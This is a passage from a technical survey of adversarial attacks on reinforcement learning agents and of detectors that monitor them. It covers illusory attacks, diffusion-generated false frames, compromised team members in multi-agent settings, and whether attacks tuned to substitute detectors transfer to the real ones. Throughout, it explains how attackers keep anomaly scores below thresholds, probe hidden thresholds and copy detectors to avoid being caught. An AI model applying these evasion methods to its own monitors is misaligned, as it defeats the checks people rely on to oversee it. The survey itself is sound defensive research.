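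The 2024 version used a detector that Haider and colleagues designed in 2023 to recognise situations unlike those in training. Several networks learn from clean episodes to predict a probability distribution for the next observation from the current observation and action. The detector scores each transition by how badly these predictions fit the observation that follows. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the detector to flag 3 percent of clean episodes. It flagged nearly all episodes under the earlier attacks but few under the illusory ones.

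The 2022 version reported the same pattern with a simpler detector. A single network predicted each observation, and the detector flagged an episode if any prediction error exceeded a threshold. The false positive rate was again about 3 percent per episode. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged. The learned attacks had a budget of ε = 0.2 on observations scaled by their largest absolute value, while the perfect attack had no budget limit.

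| Task | No attack | Attack on return only | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3.4%) | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

Each average comes from 1,000 episodes. As the theory predicts, the detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as clean episodes. It flagged the learned illusory attacks slightly more often in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, by nearly two standard errors in each.

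The perfect attack did much less damage in Hopper than in the other tasks. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes. In Pendulum, the perfect attack did slightly more damage than the learned one.

The simple detector was a weak test of the learned attack. Its network had two layers of only ten units each, so it probably predicted HalfCheetah's many joint movements poorly. Poor predictions force the owner to set a high threshold, which leaves room for false observations. Because the simulators are deterministic, a defender with a nearly exact model could set a very low threshold and catch deviations that this detector missed, although a better model would not help against the perfect attack.

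In the experiments, the attacker had an exact model of the environment because it used the simulator's own physics engine to compute how observations should continue. Someone attacking a physical robot would have only an approximate model. In an unstable system, that model's errors could make the false episode look wrong to a defender with better predictions.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learned model's prediction errors typically rise later in a sequence, especially near its end or when a robot touches something. A detector with one fixed threshold has to tolerate the largest of these errors, so an attacker can make larger changes when the errors are small. The paper's detector instead compares how well two models explain a transition and its reversal. This might expose a learned illusory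 attack, but it would not expose a perfect one, because a perfect attack's transitions have exactly the normal distribution.

### Scoring damage and detection together

Franzmeyer and colleagues combined damage and stealth in one number by setting an attack's score to zero in every episode that the detector flagged. In the 2022 version, the average scores before this adjustment were 87 percent for the attack that targets only return, 67 percent for the learned illusory attack and 57 percent for the perfect attack. With the detection rates in the table, the adjustment lowers these scores to about 3, 64 and 55 percent, respectively.

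This score does not count damage done before the alarm, and neither does the losing rate that Tekgul and colleagues reported for AD3. An attack that makes a robot fall and triggers the alarm afterwards would score zero.

Training the agent to resist attacks did little to weaken these attacks. When the agent trained alongside an attacker that tried only to lower its return, the learned illusory attack's average score fell from 67 to 65 percent, while the perfect attack's score rose from 57 to 65 percent.

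The illusory attacks took about 10 hours to train on the two simpler tasks and 20 on the running robots, compared with 6 and 12 hours for the attack that targets only the agent's return. Once trained, both kinds of attack need one pass through a network per observation.

### Whether people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the attacks. Ten graduate-level students watched clean videos of CartPole and Pendulum, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system as the introductory video.

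They judged 81 percent of clips of the attack that targeted only return to be different, compared with 32 percent of clips of the learned illusory attack and 34 percent of clean clips. The difference between the illusory and clean clips was not statistically significant.

The result suggests that people can't tell attacked clips from clean ones, but the study was too small to show this. Even if every answer were independent, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the students wrongly rejected a third of the clean clips, so they may have had too little information to judge. An operator who watches the same robot every day might do better.

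The published figures also contain inconsistencies. The percentages fit answers from nine people rather than ten, because each corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 54 per task (nine people judging six clips each). Every stated uncertainty is a third of its percentage, such as 96.3 ± 32.1, for which the usual formula would give under 3 points.

### What could break the illusion

An illusory attack works only if the attacker controls everything the defender can check. A single sensor that the attacker can't alter may be enough to reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such a sensor "reality feedback" and tested it in CartPole by letting the agent see either the true pole or the true cart.

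An agent trained against illusory attacks earned a return of 182 when it could see the true pole, but only 16 when it could see the true cart. An ordinary agent earned no more than 10 in either case. The untouched sensor therefore helped only if it measured something important and the agent had learned to rely on it. The experiment didn't measure detection, but an untouched sensor might also help a detector, because the pole's true movement depends on the cart's, and a false cart position may not fit that movement.

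Rewards could also expose the attack. In the example with two starting states, an agent that appears to choose the right action but receives no reward has immediate evidence that something is wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues reply that their agent receives no independent reward signal after training, so it can only work out its reward from its observations, which the attacker controls. They argue that even when an outside reward exists, it is often too rare or too late to reveal much about the current state.

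This assumption is reasonable for many deployed agents, since they have finished learning and no longer need rewards. But an owner can usually measure success in some way, such as by checking whether a delivery arrived, and could compare the result with what the agent observed.

The end of an episode can also reveal the attack. A CartPole episode stops when the true pole falls, but under a perfect attack the last observation may still show the pole upright. The paper's theory avoids this problem by assuming that episodes never end.

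Another possible defence is to retrain the detector on recorded attacks. This can't work against a perfect attack, because its observations don't differ statistically from normal ones. It might work against learned attacks, which depart from the dynamics, but the attacker could then train against the new detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test this. They call for better detectors and observation channels that an attacker cannot alter.

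### Generating realistic frames

A perfect attack on an agent that sees images would require a simulator that renders convincing frames in response to each action. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider illusory attacks impractical for images and propose their diffusion attack, SHIFT, as an alternative. SHIFT produced low reconstruction errors in an autoencoder, but a detector could also check whether successive frames are consistent with each other.

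The attacker trains a diffusion model on clean play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. While generating a false frame, the model combines two estimates of the noise it should remove:

Γ · (estimate using the history) + (1 − Γ) · (estimate without it)

A larger Γ makes the frame follow the history more closely. The gradient towards harmful actions favours actions with a low Q value in the true state. The diffusion model depends only on the environment, so an attacker can use one model against many agents.

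SHIFT requires the attacker to know the agent's policy and all its defences, and to see the true state in real time. The table gives returns for agents protected by DMBP, a diffusion model that tries to recover the true frames. AirSim is a driving simulator and Doom is a shooting game.

| Environment | No attack | True history, all steps | True history, 25% of steps | False history, all steps | False history, 25% of steps |
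|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

The version that follows the false history seems to do nearly as much damage when it attacks a quarter of the steps as when it attacks all of them. That quarter includes only the steps at which the attacker also pushes the agent towards a bad action. Between attacks, it still generates false frames to keep the false history going, so the agent rarely sees a true one. The other version shows the true frame whenever it isn't attacking, and in Doom it did little damage at the lower frequency.

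SHIFT has a weaker standard of consistency than an illusory attack. It counts a frame as consistent if the frame has any chance of following the history, whereas a perfect illusory attack has to show each event as often as it normally occurs. Suppose an event has a 1 in 20 chance at each step and the attacker shows it every time. Each frame is possible, but each gives the defender about 3 nats (ln 20) of evidence of an attack.

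The version that follows the false history also leaves out the agent's last action when it generates a frame. Sun, Liu and colleagues did this to give the model more freedom to mislead the agent, but a frame can then show the result of an action the agent did not take. A detector that predicts frames from actions, as visual foresight does, might flag the mismatch.

### How detectors responded to the false frames

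Two of the detectors in the SHIFT study measured how much each Freeway frame differed from the one before. They used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the other. One detector raised an alarm if three consecutive distances were far above the median for clean frames, and the other applied a CUSUM rule to the distances. None of the study's detectors used the agent's actions.

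Neither detector detected either version of SHIFT. But both also missed some much simpler attacks, including PGD with ε = 1/255, rotating the image by one degree and shifting it slightly. The agent in this test had a different diffusion-based defence, and these attacks harmed it less than SHIFT did. Rotation, for example, left the agent with a return of 27.2, higher than under either version of SHIFT.

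Other results suggest that the two detectors were too crude to measure stealth. Both caught a small-budget version of the attack from Huang and colleagues, which had an average distance between frames of 0.00088, but missed the version of SHIFT with an average of 0.00089. The study reports only whether each detector caught each attack, not detection or false positive rates, so readers cannot tell how close the decisions were.

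A third detector, DIRE, looks for images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, lets a diffusion model reconstruct it and measures the error, which is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on these errors, using clean game frames and ordinary generated ones. The classifier detected 98 percent of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95 percent in Freeway, but only 3 to 5 percent of SHIFT's frames.

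SHIFT's frames may look real to the classifier because the push towards harmful actions moves them away from what a diffusion model would normally produce, which raises the error the classifier relies on. But the classifier was trained without any SHIFT frames. A defender who included some might detect many more, at least until the attacker adapted.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe a conflict between changing what an image means, matching the history the agent has seen, and staying close to the true frames. Small pixel changes do well on the last two but don't change the meaning. Following the false history the agent has been shown changes the meaning and stays consistent with that history, but a single true frame can expose the attack. Following the true history keeps most of each frame accurate, but objects may vanish abruptly. The conflict is a pattern in existing attacks. Sun, Liu and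 colleagues don't prove that it holds for every attack, and they leave open whether a better one could avoid it.

### Correlated perturbations

Another way to connect an attack's steps is to make each perturbation depend on earlier ones. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* does this with a transformer, a network that processes sequences. The attack is designed mainly to do more damage, on the grounds that earlier attacks' perturbations were too weakly connected over time.

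Correlated perturbations can be much harder to detect, even if the attacker is not trying to hide, but they do not guarantee consistent observations. In the example where x becomes 1.1x + u, adding 0.05 to every observation leaves a gap of 0.005 between each observation and its prediction. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.05 leaves a gap of 0.105, which is 21 times as large. To leave no gap, the perturbation has to follow the system's dynamics and grow by 10 percent per step.

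Correlating the perturbations may help even less in images. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested an attack with a budget of 15/255 in Freeway, with and without tying each perturbation to the previous one. Tying them together barely changed the reconstruction error, from 6.06 to 6.01, and raised the average distance between consecutive frames from 0.00134 to 0.00163. Both frame-distance detectors caught both forms of the attack.

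## Detecting a compromised agent in a cooperating team

A perfect illusory attack leaves a lone agent with no evidence that its observations are false. In a team, other agents with their own sensors may still notice when one member acts strangely. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early study of attacks on teams, suggested that agents could estimate one another's action values and use the estimates to identify malicious members.

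*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents a detector based on a similar idea. The attacker controls the actions of one team member, and the other members act as detectors. The attacker can choose any action open to that member, so there is no perturbation budget. To evade detection, the attacker has to harm the team through actions that the other members would expect. The detector also covers attacks on one member's observations, since the other members see only the resulting actions.

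### Predicting a team-mate's actions

Each agent receives its own observations, and the whole team shares one reward. Once training has fixed the team's policies, every agent gets a separate predictor for each of its team-mates, so a team of ten needs 90. Each predictor is a recurrent network that takes the agent's own observations so far and outputs a probability for each action the team-mate might take next. It learns from 20,000 episodes of normal play.

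The detector scores each action a that the team-mate takes by

z = ln(p(a) / maxₐ′ p(a′))

where p is the predicted probability. Suppose the predictor gives "advance" a probability of 0.6, "hold" 0.3 and "retreat" 0.1. Advancing then scores 0, holding −0.69 and retreating −1.79. Dividing by the highest probability allows for vague predictions. If all the actions are equally likely, each of them scores 0.

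The normality score c is the average of z over the last w steps, or over the whole episode so far if w is infinite. The detector raises an alarm when c falls below a threshold τ.

This alarm goes off only when the average score is too low. An agent that always takes the most likely action scores 0 and never sets it off, even if a normal agent would take that action only 60 percent of the time. With τ = −0.5, an attacker in the example could also retreat on 28 percent of the steps, compared with 10 percent for a normal agent, and advance on the rest. The attacker could save the retreats for the moments when they do the most harm, as long as the average stays above τ.

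### The worst-case attack as a learning problem

Kazari and colleagues then asked how much harm an attacker could do with white-box access to the detector, including every predictor and threshold. The attacker's problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−Rₜ)], subject to E[cₜⁱ] ≥ τⁱ for every step t and every team-mate i

Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, so the first expression is the negative of the team's expected discounted return. The constraint keeps the average normality score that each team-mate i computes at or above that team-mate's threshold.

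An attack that meets the constraint is called "expectedly undetectable", but it can still set off alarms. If the score at some step is spread evenly around the threshold, half the episodes raise an alarm at that step. An attack can also break the constraint because a few episodes have very low scores, yet go undetected in most others.

The constraint is hard to handle because each score depends on a window of past actions. Kazari and colleagues therefore replaced it with a limit on the discounted sum of the single-step scores:

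E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ zₜⁱ] ≥ τⁱ / (1 − γ)

They proved that every attack allowed by the original constraint also meets the new one. The best attack under the new constraint is therefore at least as harmful as the best under the original. A defender who could compute that attack exactly would have an upper limit on the damage from expectedly undetectable attacks.

The limit may be loose for short episodes because its right-hand side sums the threshold over infinitely many steps. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 25 steps, the attacker's average z could be 4.5 times as far below zero as the threshold.

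The last step turns the constraint into a penalty. The attacker trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

−Rₜ + Σᵢ λᵢ zₜⁱ

Since z is never positive, it penalizes the attacker for every unexpected action, and the weight λᵢ scales the penalty for actions that team-mate i does not expect. The attacker adjusts each weight by dual ascent between rounds of training, as in the learned illusory attacks.

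In theory, this finds the best attack under the relaxed constraint if the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal attacker for each set of weights. Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, so the damage a trained attacker causes is only a lower bound on the damage possible.

### How much damage goes undetected

The tests used two battles from the game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten; Tag, where three agents chase a fourth; and Level-Based Foraging, where five agents collect food on a grid. Two non-adaptive attacks served as a baseline. The action attack controls one agent with a network trained only to lower the team's reward. The observation attack, taken from the 2020 study, perturbs one agent's observations to make it follow a harmful policy.

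The detector recognised both attacks easily. When each whole episode counted as one case, the AUROC was at least 0.999 in the two battles and at least 0.96 in Tag. In the foraging task it was 0.979 for the action attack and 0.873 for the observation attack. In the larger battle, which can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average at a false positive rate near zero. Detection took a larger share of the 25-step episodes in Tag, where normal agents' first moves are almost random.

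For the adaptive attack, Kazari and colleagues trained attackers with several sets of weights and plotted the team's remaining performance against the share of attacked episodes that the detector caught. This plot is more informative than a detection rate alone, because an attacker that evades every alarm by behaving almost normally poses little threat, while one that is caught half the time may still ruin the other half of the episodes.

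In three of the four tasks, attackers had to do less damage to become harder to detect. But in the foraging task, one attacker did as much damage as the action attack while the detector caught only about 20 percent of its episodes. Even if every alarm had stopped the attack before it did any damage, this attacker would still have done about 80 percent of its damage.

Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another's actions. The task may also need such precise cooperation that a small change in behaviour can spoil it. For example, if two agents have to reach an item together, one that stops a square short wastes the other's effort, even though nearly all of its moves were normal.

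The damage also depends on what the team does after an alarm. Dán's 2025 slides, *From Pixels to Policies*, list win rates of 0 for an ordinary team, 0.36 for a team that detects and responds, 0.35 for the best of three alternative defences, and 0.75 for an "oracle". If the oracle is a team that knows from the start which agent is compromised, perfect detection would roughly double the wins, but the team would still lose a quarter of its games.

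### Continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so a predictor can't list a probability for each one. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the network predict a Gaussian distribution instead, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score becomes

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the prediction is right, normal scores for actions with d dimensions have a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2. The detector standardises each score and keeps two CUSUM sums, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. Each sum grows only when the deviation exceeds an allowance w, here measured in standard deviations. The second sum catches an agent that always takes the most likely action, which the earlier detector missed, because that agent's scores are too high.

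Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on Tag and three other tasks: Multiwalker, where five robots carry a package; World Comm, where four agents chase a fifth; and Pistonball, where ten pistons move a ball. The table gives the team's average return, with the per-episode AUROC in brackets. In the random attack, the compromised agent picks actions at random. The last two columns show results for detector-aware attackers trained with a lower and a higher penalty weight.

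| Task | No attack | Action attack | Random attack | Detector-aware, lower weight | Detector-aware, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −96.9 (0.929) | −89.6 (0.954) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 65.1 (0.988) | 69.2 (0.968) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 27.8 (0.992) | 30.1 (0.912) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 95.5 (0.907) | 139.3 (0.876) |

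Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with "very limited impact" can partly escape detection. They call the random attack's effect in World Comm negligible, but it did two-thirds as much damage as the action attack, and the detector's AUROC against it was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, an attack that nudges each action along a gradient lowered the return from −12.7 to −42.7, with a detection AUROC of 0.674.

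The table also shows that a random attack can be a greater threat than a detector-aware one. In Tag, the random attack did slightly more damage than the attacker with the higher weight and was harder to detect. In World Comm, it did almost the same damage and was much harder to detect. In Multiwalker, raising the weight made the attack weaker and easier to detect, the opposite of its intended effect.

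A poorly chosen penalty may be part of the cause. The penalty subtracted λ|z − m| from the attacker's reward at each step for each observing team-mate, where m is the mean normal score. Normal scores vary around m, so the penalty discourages normal behaviour as well as detectable behaviour. In Multiwalker, where actions have four dimensions, an agent that behaved perfectly normally would still lose about 1.1λ per step.

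The detector's formula seems to allow a more direct attack, which Kazari and colleagues did not try. In Multiwalker, with w = 0.5, neither sum grows as long as (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) stays between about 2.6 and 5.4. An attacker who knows μ and Σ could pick the most harmful action in that range at every step and never raise an alarm, whatever the threshold. The action would have to fall in the range for every observer, and if their predictions were precise, the range might contain no harmful actions.

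They acknowledge that a Gaussian can be a poor fit. If a team-mate passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, the predicted Gaussian is centred on the obstacle. To support the assumption, they compared average normal scores with −d/2 and found close agreement, for example −2.01 against −2 in Multiwalker. But the average equals −d/2 for any distribution whose mean and covariance the network predicts correctly, so this check can't show that the actions are Gaussian.

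Monitoring actions worked clearly better than monitoring observations, at least in this setting. When each agent looked for anomalies in its own observations, the AUROC for detecting the action attack fell from 0.996 to 0.61 in Multiwalker and from 0.993 to 0.55 in Tag.

For some games, the attacker's best strategy can be derived instead of trained. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) defines a class of attacks with the best possible trade-off between damage and detectability, and proves that a generalised CUSUM rule is asymptotically optimal for detecting them. In a traffic routing game, the rule effectively limited the loss an attacker could cause.

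### More than one compromised agent

In the main tests, only one agent is compromised, and it is the same agent throughout the episode. The 2025 study also tested two compromised agents at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and the AUROC stayed above 0.98. However, these attackers did not try to evade the detector.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker switch targets. At each step, a learned policy picks one agent and a harmful action for it, and the attacker perturbs that agent's observation to make it take that action. The attacker has black-box access to the agents and computes the perturbations on imitations of them.

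In a StarCraft battle with 27 agents, the attack cut the win rate from 94 to 28 percent. Chen and colleagues ran the 2023 detector on this attack and reported an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.36. Under an attack that controlled one fixed agent, the win rate was 39 percent and the detector's F1 score was 0.65. Switching between agents may help the attack evade detection because the detector evaluates each agent separately. If the attacker spread its perturbations evenly across the 27 agents, each would be under attack on fewer than 4 percent of the steps.

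This attacker was not trained against the detector, so a version that was might be even harder to catch. But the F1 scores are hard to compare with the earlier results because Chen and colleagues report neither the alarm threshold nor the proportion of attacked cases.

Compromised agents can also work together. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of two to four that pool their observations. In one version, each compromised agent attacks only when a network predicts that the moment is valuable, and otherwise behaves normally and shares its observations. With four such agents in one StarCraft battle, the attackers' reward was 18.57 and the 2023 detector raised 1.45 alarms per step. With four agents attacking independently, the reward was 17.64 and the detector raised 2.45 alarms per step.

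The coordinated attack was therefore better on both counts, but 1.45 alarms per step is hardly stealthy. The figure is also hard to interpret without the number of alarms in clean play. Niu and colleagues averaged over only three steps and set the threshold at −0.3. The normal agent in the example with "advance", "hold" and "retreat" has an average score of −0.39, so it would often set off this alarm too.

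Timing mattered more for damage than for stealth. When the attackers struck equally often but at random moments, they set off about as many alarms but earned less reward. The detector's score was not part of their training objective, so these results don't show what a group trained to evade it could do.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for compromised traffic signals using each signal's record of observations, actions and rewards. It tests only fixed attack patterns, such as random noise or a constant action, so it does not show whether the detector would catch an attack designed to evade it.

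### What the team has to know and trust

All of these predictors learn from team-mates whose policies are fixed. If the owner retrains one agent or replaces it with a different model, its normal behaviour may raise alarms until the other agents have new predictors. Agents must also be able to see their team-mates' actions or infer them, for instance from changes in position.

Kazari and colleagues count an attack as detected as soon as any uncompromised agent raises an alarm. A real team doesn't know which agents are uncompromised, and an attacker who also controls an agent's alarms could accuse a healthy team-mate. If the team removes the accused agent, the attacker has used the detector to do damage. Requiring alarms from several agents, which the 2025 study mentions as an option, would stop one false accuser but would miss attacks that only one team-mate can see.

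Some researchers therefore try to limit the damage without identifying the attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns against relying on detection alone and recommends restricting permissions, resources and interactions to limit the harm an unidentified attacker can do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) trains a team to plan for the worst actions that a hidden group of members could substitute for their own, and does not try to identify those members.

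## How much the attacker must know about the detector

In published tests, some attackers knew every weight and threshold of the detector, while others did not know that a detector existed. In the table, "none" means that the attack did not use the detector under test.

| Defence or attack | Access to the agent | Access to the detector | Adaptive? | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight | White-box | None | No | Its designers, Lin, Liu and colleagues |
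| Visual foresight, rebuilt | White-box | None | No | Outsiders, Tekgul and colleagues |
| AD3 | White-box | None | No | Its designers, Tekgul and colleagues |
| Detector with denoiser | White-box | White-box | Yes, but with a flawed objective | Its designers, Xiong and colleagues |
| Curvature detector | White-box | White-box | Yes | Its designers, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen |
| Team-mate predictors | Controls one agent | White-box | Yes | Their designers, Kazari and colleagues |
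| Team-mate predictors, switching attack | Black-box | None | No | Outsiders, Chen and colleagues |
| Team-mate predictors, coordinated attack | Controls two to four agents | None | No | Outsiders, Niu and colleagues |
| *PolicyGuard* (backdoors) | Trains the agent | White-box, but to an earlier version | Yes | Its designers |
| Attack on a shop's orders | White-box | None | Yes, against the best possible detector | The attack's designers, Russo and Proutiere |
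| Illusory attacks | Black-box | None | Yes, against detectors in general | The attack's designers, Franzmeyer and colleagues |
| SHIFT | White-box | White-box to one autoencoder, none to the other detectors | In part | The attack's designers, Sun, Liu and colleagues |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | White-box or black-box | None | No | The attack's designers |

The detector's own designers ran every test in which the attacker had access to the detector. This is true even of SHIFT, because Sun, Liu and colleagues built the autoencoder themselves to measure their attack. Outsiders have tested several detectors, but always without access. Designers know their detector best, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack once the detector seems to withstand it.

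### If the attacker knows everything

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the users can change. Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle because designs are hard to keep secret. Employees change jobs, suppliers need documents, and customers take products apart. An owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design that thousands of machines share may take years. The principle suits these detectors because published papers describe all of them, and Tekgul and colleagues have also released AD3's code.

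A successful white-box attack proves that the detector has a gap. One perturbation within the budget that misleads the agent without raising an alarm is enough, regardless of how it was found.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. An attacker who knows everything can do anything a less informed attacker can, so the worst damage possible with full knowledge is an upper limit for every attacker with the same budget. But an experiment measures only the damage that one search found, which may be far below that limit. For instance, if Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen had stopped after feature matching, their curvature detector would have looked much stronger than it did under their next attack.

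One can reasonably argue against judging detectors by white-box tests alone. Real attackers rarely have a detector's weights, which the owner may keep on a private server. An attacker with enough access to copy them may also be able to disable the detector or send commands straight to the motors, and would then not need subtle perturbations. By this argument, a detector that fails a white-box test may still stop most real attackers.

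The argument is plausible but hard to check, because nearly all known attacks on these agents are experiments. It is also weaker for products with a built-in detector. Anyone who buys a robot can try to extract its weights and then attack other robots of the same model that they never controlled. The argument also matters only if attackers need the weights, and they may not.

### What a partly informed attacker lacks

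Grey-box access can mean knowing different things about the detector, and some of that knowledge helps the attacker much more than the rest. A perfect illusory attack, which keeps everything the agent observes statistically normal, requires knowing only that a detector exists. For other attacks, the detector's design matters more, because an attacker who knows it can work out which quantity to keep normal. For example, an attacker who knows that AD3 counts pairs of actions can concentrate on those pairs and ignore how the frames look.

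With the training data, an attacker can build a copy of the detector, and with the threshold, they can tell how far the attack can go before it is detected. If the detector uses random numbers, an attacker who knows how it generates them can average over the possible draws. An attacker who also knows the actual draws, perhaps because the software always starts from the same seed, can treat the detector as deterministic.

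An attacker who has access to the agent may also have most of the detector. The curvature detector, for example, computes its score from the agent's network. An attacker who has the agent's weights and has read the paper lacks only the step size, the threshold, and the mean and spread of the score in clean play, and can measure the mean and spread by running the agent. If the agent were published, keeping this detector private would therefore hide very little.

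An attacker can copy a detector that learns only from clean play, even when the detector is a separate network, because clean play is the easiest data to get. Anyone who can run the agent in the same environment can record clean episodes, train a similar network on them, and use more clean episodes to set the threshold. AD3 needs only 36 episodes of recorded actions, while visual foresight needs a million frames, which a simulator can produce in hours.

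The attacker's copy of the detector will not have the same weights as the original, because training starts from random values. The two should mostly agree about clean observations, since both learned from the same kind of data. They may disagree about observations that never occur in clean play, and the attacker searches among those. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether an attack on the copy also works on the original.

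Imitation is also harder if the attacker can't run the agent, or if the owner's environment has peculiarities that a simulator lacks, such as the noise of a particular camera.

### Do attacks on a substitute detector carry over?

There is little direct evidence on how much an attacker must know about a reinforcement learning agent's detector. Nobody appears to have trained a substitute detector, tuned an attack to evade it, and then run that attack on an agent protected by the original detector.

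The closest attempt is the adaptive test in *PolicyGuard*, where the attacker tuned a trigger to one version of the detector and was tested against another. The second version's AUROC in Breakout was 0.837, close to the detector's average of 0.856 for this type of attack across games, so the tuning seems to have helped the attacker little. However, *PolicyGuard* does not report results for the tuned trigger against the first version. The trigger may have failed there too, in which case the test cannot show whether evasion transfers from one version to another. The attack was also a backdoor, so its trigger had to keep working after the attacker had trained a new agent with it.

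By contrast, the learned illusory attacks evaded the two detectors they were later tested against most of the time, although Franzmeyer and colleagues had used neither in training. In effect, the environment's dynamics served as the substitute detector. Because these dynamics came from the simulator's own physics, the substitute was more accurate than one most attackers could train.

Results for other detectors are mixed. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) tested attackers who could alter two sensor channels of a hydraulic system. When the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, the median harm was 0.155 on the study's standardised scale. When they used substitute detectors with the same architecture, some of them trained on only a tenth of the data, it was between 0.058 and 0.156. With a different architecture,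 it was 0.089. The real detector's signal barely changed in any of these cases, but the study measured that change with a linear approximation, which may not hold for large perturbations.

For detectors of AI-generated images, by contrast, *RAID* found that a single substitute worked only if it belonged to the same family of architectures as the target. Among detectors built on CLIP, a widely used image network, attacks tuned to one succeeded against another at least 77.6 percent of the time. The results may differ because detectors in a hydraulic system all have to learn the same physical relations between sensors, while image detectors can rely on different clues.

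An attacker without access to the agent also needs an attack built on a substitute agent to work on the real one. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, FGSM lowered a DQN agent's average Pong score from 19.8 to −20.3 when it used the agent's own gradients, but only to 18.4 when it used a substitute's. The paper's learned attack lowered the score to −21.0 with full access and to −18.3 with a substitute. Learned attacks may therefore transfer better than single-step gradient attacks such as FGSM, but some of the paper's data are unreliable. In Qbert, each of the 36 average scores under attack is the same to two decimals in the white-box and black-box tests, which would almost never happen in independent runs.

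Even if an attack transfers well to the real detector on single observations, the detector may still catch it, because perturbing many observations gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm.

### Hidden thresholds, secret keys and untouched sensors

An owner might publish a detector's design and keep only its threshold secret, as though it were a key. A threshold makes a poor key because it has so few useful values. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 1 percent per observation puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering it to 1.6 would raise the rate to about 5 percent, or 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. An attacker who keeps every score below 1.6 is therefore safe from any owner who would not accept that many, without knowing the threshold. (A detector that adds up scores could still notice that they stay unusually high.)

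An attacker who can see alarms doesn't need even this margin. Each trial shows whether the threshold is above or below the score just tried, so ten trials can narrow the range of possible thresholds a thousandfold. Guessing a 128-bit key is much harder, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was.

The detector's weights are also doubtful as a secret key, although they have far more possible values than a threshold. Retraining changes the weights but not necessarily which observations set off the alarm, so an attack on the old detector may still work on the new one.

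A sensor that the attacker can't alter gives protection that doesn't depend on keeping the detector secret. In the example with two sensors, the attack failed when the attacker couldn't alter y, however well the attacker knew the detector.

### The cost of computing an attack

The strongest published attack on the curvature detector takes up to 30,000 search steps per observation, or 39 seconds at 1.3 milliseconds per gradient. The next frame arrives in 16 milliseconds, which is enough time for only 12 steps. The Atari agents that Tekgul and colleagues attacked choose a new action only on every fourth frame, but the 67 milliseconds between decisions still allow only about 50 steps.

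The true computing time is probably longer. The detector's score contains a gradient, so the attacker also has to differentiate through that gradient. Against the first-order version of the detector, the attack also averages over 50 noise draws, which would take about half an hour per observation if the attacker processed them one at a time. Parallel processors would speed up the averaging, but the search steps must still run one after another.

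The time needed to compute an attack protects the agent less than it seems to, because an attacker can do most of the computation in advance. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* trains a network on 40,000 recorded episodes. The trained network then produces a perturbation in 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, depending on the task. The training loss rewards harmful actions and small perturbations. Adding a penalty for the detector's score would slow training but not the finished network, which would be the same size. Universal perturbations are even faster.

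Attacks prepared this way might be less precise than a 30,000-step search, and nobody appears to have tried one on the curvature detector. But a test that relies on the time limit should include them.

Many systems give the attacker enough time for a 39-second search. A shop's agent, for example, may place only one order a day.

### Who moves last

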